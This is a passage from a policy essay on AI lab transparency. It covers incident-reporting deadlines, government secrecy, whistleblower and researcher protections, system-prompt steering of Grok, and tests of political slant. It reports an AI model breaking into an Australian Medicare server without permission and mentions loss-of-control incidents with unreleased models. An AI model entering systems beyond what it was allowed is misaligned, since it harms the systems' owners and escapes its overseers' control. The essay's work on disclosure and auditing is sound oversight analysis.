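A more workable promise would have two stages. Within 48 hours of finding evidence that a model had entered an outside system without permission, the lab would tell the system's owner and the country's cybersecurity agency what it knew. A full report would follow within 30 days. European privacy law already has a similar rule, which gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator and lets it supply missing details later. For minor misbehavior by models inside the lab, monthly totals by type would be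 enough.

OpenAI's own targets were a step in this direction. According to an Australian official's summary of press reports, the company would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. But the summary gives no limit for incidents that need a long investigation, and OpenAI gave a long investigation as its reason for the delay in the Medicare case.

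Someone also has to check what a lab leaves out of its reports. In September, ten House members from both parties warned against relying on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that a month earlier, 23 members had complained that Anthropic hadn't released its incident logs. An auditor could compare a sample of a lab's logs with the reports it had filed, without the lab having to publish the logs.

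### Secrets that labs share with governments

Governments sometimes want secrecy too. In the Medicare case, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. That was sensible while staff were fixing the server, but such an agreement could also let a government hide that it had failed to notice a break-in.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated for 18 days over the export controls that had forced the company to withdraw two models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), a group of senators complained that the talks took place "outside of public view". The same month, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after its own discussions with the administration. The senators accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but argued that opaque and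 improvised decisions could do wider harm.

The voluntary scheme Trump ordered on 2 June would be a more regular channel. Under it, labs could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly doesn't authorize licensing. Reports from August that officials had adopted a classified framework remain unconfirmed.

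A lab could promise to publish the date, subject and outcome of every government request to restrict or change a model, as soon as the law allows. Phone and internet companies already publish counts of government requests for user data. The lab could leave out what government testers found about a weapon, but customers would still know that officials had influenced the product.

### Protecting employees and outside researchers

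Some omissions will become known only if an employee reveals them. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups said that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The coalition also asked senators to consider whistleblower protection.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The California State Assembly's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would have done little to protect an OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn Australia in August, and the engineer would have had to rely on more general employment law.

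A lab could go further than the law requires by promising in every contract not to dismiss or sue people, or withhold their shares, for reporting an incident in good faith to the victim, a regulator or an embedded evaluator. Anyone the lab punished could sue for breach of contract. The promise should also cover contractors. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. If labs published their standard contracts and exit agreements, former employees could check whether such clauses had returned.

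A lab's terms of use may prohibit the tests that outside researchers want to run, and the lab can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that labs promise to do neither if the researchers test in good faith, protect users' privacy and report dangerous flaws responsibly. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't bind the labs, and testing a chatbot for political slant may not count as security research.

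A lab could make such a promise checkable by publishing how many researchers' accounts it had closed and why, and by letting those researchers appeal to someone outside the company. Without these checks, the lab could treat an embarrassing study as a violation of its rules. The promise would also help outsiders investigate the second concern, what chatbots tell the public.

### How a lab can steer a chatbot's answers

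A lab's influence begins with training, when it chooses the text a model learns from. Later, people or other models rate sample answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters prefer one way of describing immigration, the model may adopt it without anyone intending a slant.

The lab also writes instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question. Users normally don't see them. The prompt can contain something as harmless as the date, but it can also specify which topics the model should avoid or which people it should trust. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but an employee can change an instruction in minutes.

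When a chatbot searches the web, its software decides which pages the model reads. A lab could favor publishers it has deals with, or leave out critics of its owner, and the answer would still have accurate citations. Advertising adds a commercial motive. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, promising to label them and keep them from influencing answers.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

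Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, is the best-documented example of steering by instruction. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

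In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. Outsiders could connect the two because xAI had kept its promise to publish Grok's instructions. But in its apology, xAI blamed other code, active for 16 hours, which had passed older instructions to Grok and made it imitate the extremist posts it was replying to. The published instructions were therefore an incomplete record of what had shaped Grok's answers.

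Users then noticed that the next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said that nobody had told the model to do this, and that it had inferred it should find out what the company or Musk thought. If so, people could have found the problem only by testing the model's behavior, even if they had its complete instructions.

### Measuring political slant

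The New York Times compared Grok's answers to 41 survey questions over time to test whether that year's changes had moved it politically. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right since May, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. This method detects change well, but it doesn't establish which answers were originally neutral.

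The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked people what they perceived. In their 2025 study, about 10,000 Americans compared 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, participants judged nearly all the models to lean left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant, though Republicans saw more of it. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw.

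Anthropic used a third method in November 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for an essay defending a policy and an essay attacking it. Another model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Small differences mean little because Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main judge, but it published the method so that others could repeat the test.

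These last two results are compatible, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when someone asks it a direct question. A buyer who wants a research assistant may care most about even-handed essays, while a voter asking which tax plan is better needs even-handed answers. Labs have since replaced all these models, so a promise to test for slant has to apply to each new version.

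### Why neutrality is disputed

If a user asks a chatbot whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, giving equal weight to both answers would misrepresent the evidence. Evidence can't settle whether abortion should be legal, and many people would want the chatbot to explain the main positions without choosing one. Most political questions mix facts with values. For example, economists can estimate how a higher minimum wage affects employment, but how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth is a value judgment.

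Placing every answer midway between the two American parties wouldn't solve this either, because the midpoint moves whenever a party changes its position and means little to a user in India. If a chatbot refuses to discuss politics at all, users learn less about what their governments do. A lab therefore can't credibly promise neutrality, but it can promise to publish the standard it uses and apply it equally to everyone.

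In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, so the government took a side in a political dispute while demanding neutrality.

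In practice the rules rely heavily on disclosure. A vendor can show that it complies by disclosing its instructions, specifications or test results, and generally doesn't have to reveal the model weights. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor didn't comply, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. That gives labs a financial reason to keep records of how they shape their models' answers, but political appointees could also threaten cancellation to demand answers they like.

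Grok shows how much depends on enforcement. In February 2026, a coalition of more than 30 groups told the budget office that Grok's failures were "patently incompatible" with these requirements, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Several agencies were nevertheless using Grok to some extent, and the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring its application for a high-level security authorization. The groups are critics of Grok, and their letter does not establish that xAI broke a contract.

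Congress would have trouble imposing a neutrality standard on all AI labs. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies' choices about which posts to show are generally protected speech. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are also protected, but a law dictating their political balance would certainly be challenged in court. Voluntary promises may therefore achieve more on neutrality than on safety testing, where Congress has much more freedom to legislate.

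### Promises about answers, and how to check them

| Promise | How outsiders could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the chatbot's behavior rules and all its operating instructions | An auditor compares the published text with what the running model receives | A slant that comes from training |
| Record every change, with the time, the reason and who approved it, and publish the record within 24 hours | The auditor looks for changes in the software that are missing from the record | A misleading reason |
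| Label paid content and keep it from influencing answers | Testers ask the same questions with and without advertising | Favors that involve no payment |
| Let outsiders test each major version for slant and publish the results | Several groups with different politics repeat the tests, partly with unpublished questions | Topics that nobody thought to test |
| Refuse secret instructions from owners, investors or governments to favor anyone | The auditor searches the records and interviews staff in private | A spoken order that leaves no trace |

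The advertising promise is the easiest to test. Suppose testers ask 1,000 shopping questions from accounts that see ads and the same 1,000 from accounts that don't. The chatbot recommends a sponsor's product in 24% of answers to the first group and 20% to the second. If advertising had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so the testers would have good reason to repeat the experiment and ask for the lab's records. A lab that had promised to keep advertising out of its answers could also face a deception case.

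The promise to refuse secret instructions is the hardest to check, and the most important when a single person controls the company. An owner who can order a change to the instructions can usually order staff to leave it out of the published record. The lab could make changes harder to hide by requiring two employees in different departments to approve each one and automatically sending a copy to the auditor. In an emergency, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, staff should be able to make the change at once and get the second approval within a day.

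The promise should cover favorable treatment as well as censorship. A government might ask a lab to have its model praise a policy, or an investor might want less critical answers about a company it owns. An airline that builds a customer service bot on a lab's model can reasonably tell it to recommend the airline's own flights, because customers know whose bot it is. But people using the lab's general chatbot wouldn't know that a government or investor had influenced its answers.

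### When secrecy should end

Labs have good reasons to withhold some information for a while. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described an unfixed security hole, and publishing it that day would have helped criminals. Early findings are also often wrong, so a lab that had to publish every suspicion might accuse the wrong model or alarm people whose data was safe. A chatbot's instructions can reveal how the lab detects attempts to misuse it. The lab could black out those details in the published version if an auditor had read the whole text.

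Other industries have found ways to limit such delays. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Under a rule adopted in 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company can't postpone the disclosure itself, but the Attorney General can, at first for up to 30 days, if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

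A lab could adopt a similar rule for anything it withholds. It would record the reason, the event that would end the secrecy, and a latest date for publication, which only someone outside the lab could extend. Without that date, the lab could call the secrecy temporary indefinitely. For a security hole, the lab might publish 30 days after the owner fixes it or takes the system offline, and no later than 90 days after discovery.

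Under this rule and a 48-hour deadline for private notice, the public would have heard about the Medicare break-in by 19 September, only five days earlier than it did. Services Australia would have benefited most, because it could have closed the security hole much sooner.

Some details should stay secret indefinitely, such as instructions for making a pathogen or a way around a safeguard that nobody knows how to repair. The lab should still disclose publicly that an incident happened, when it happened, what kind of system it affected and how serious it was. A regulator should keep the withheld details and check every year whether they are still dangerous.
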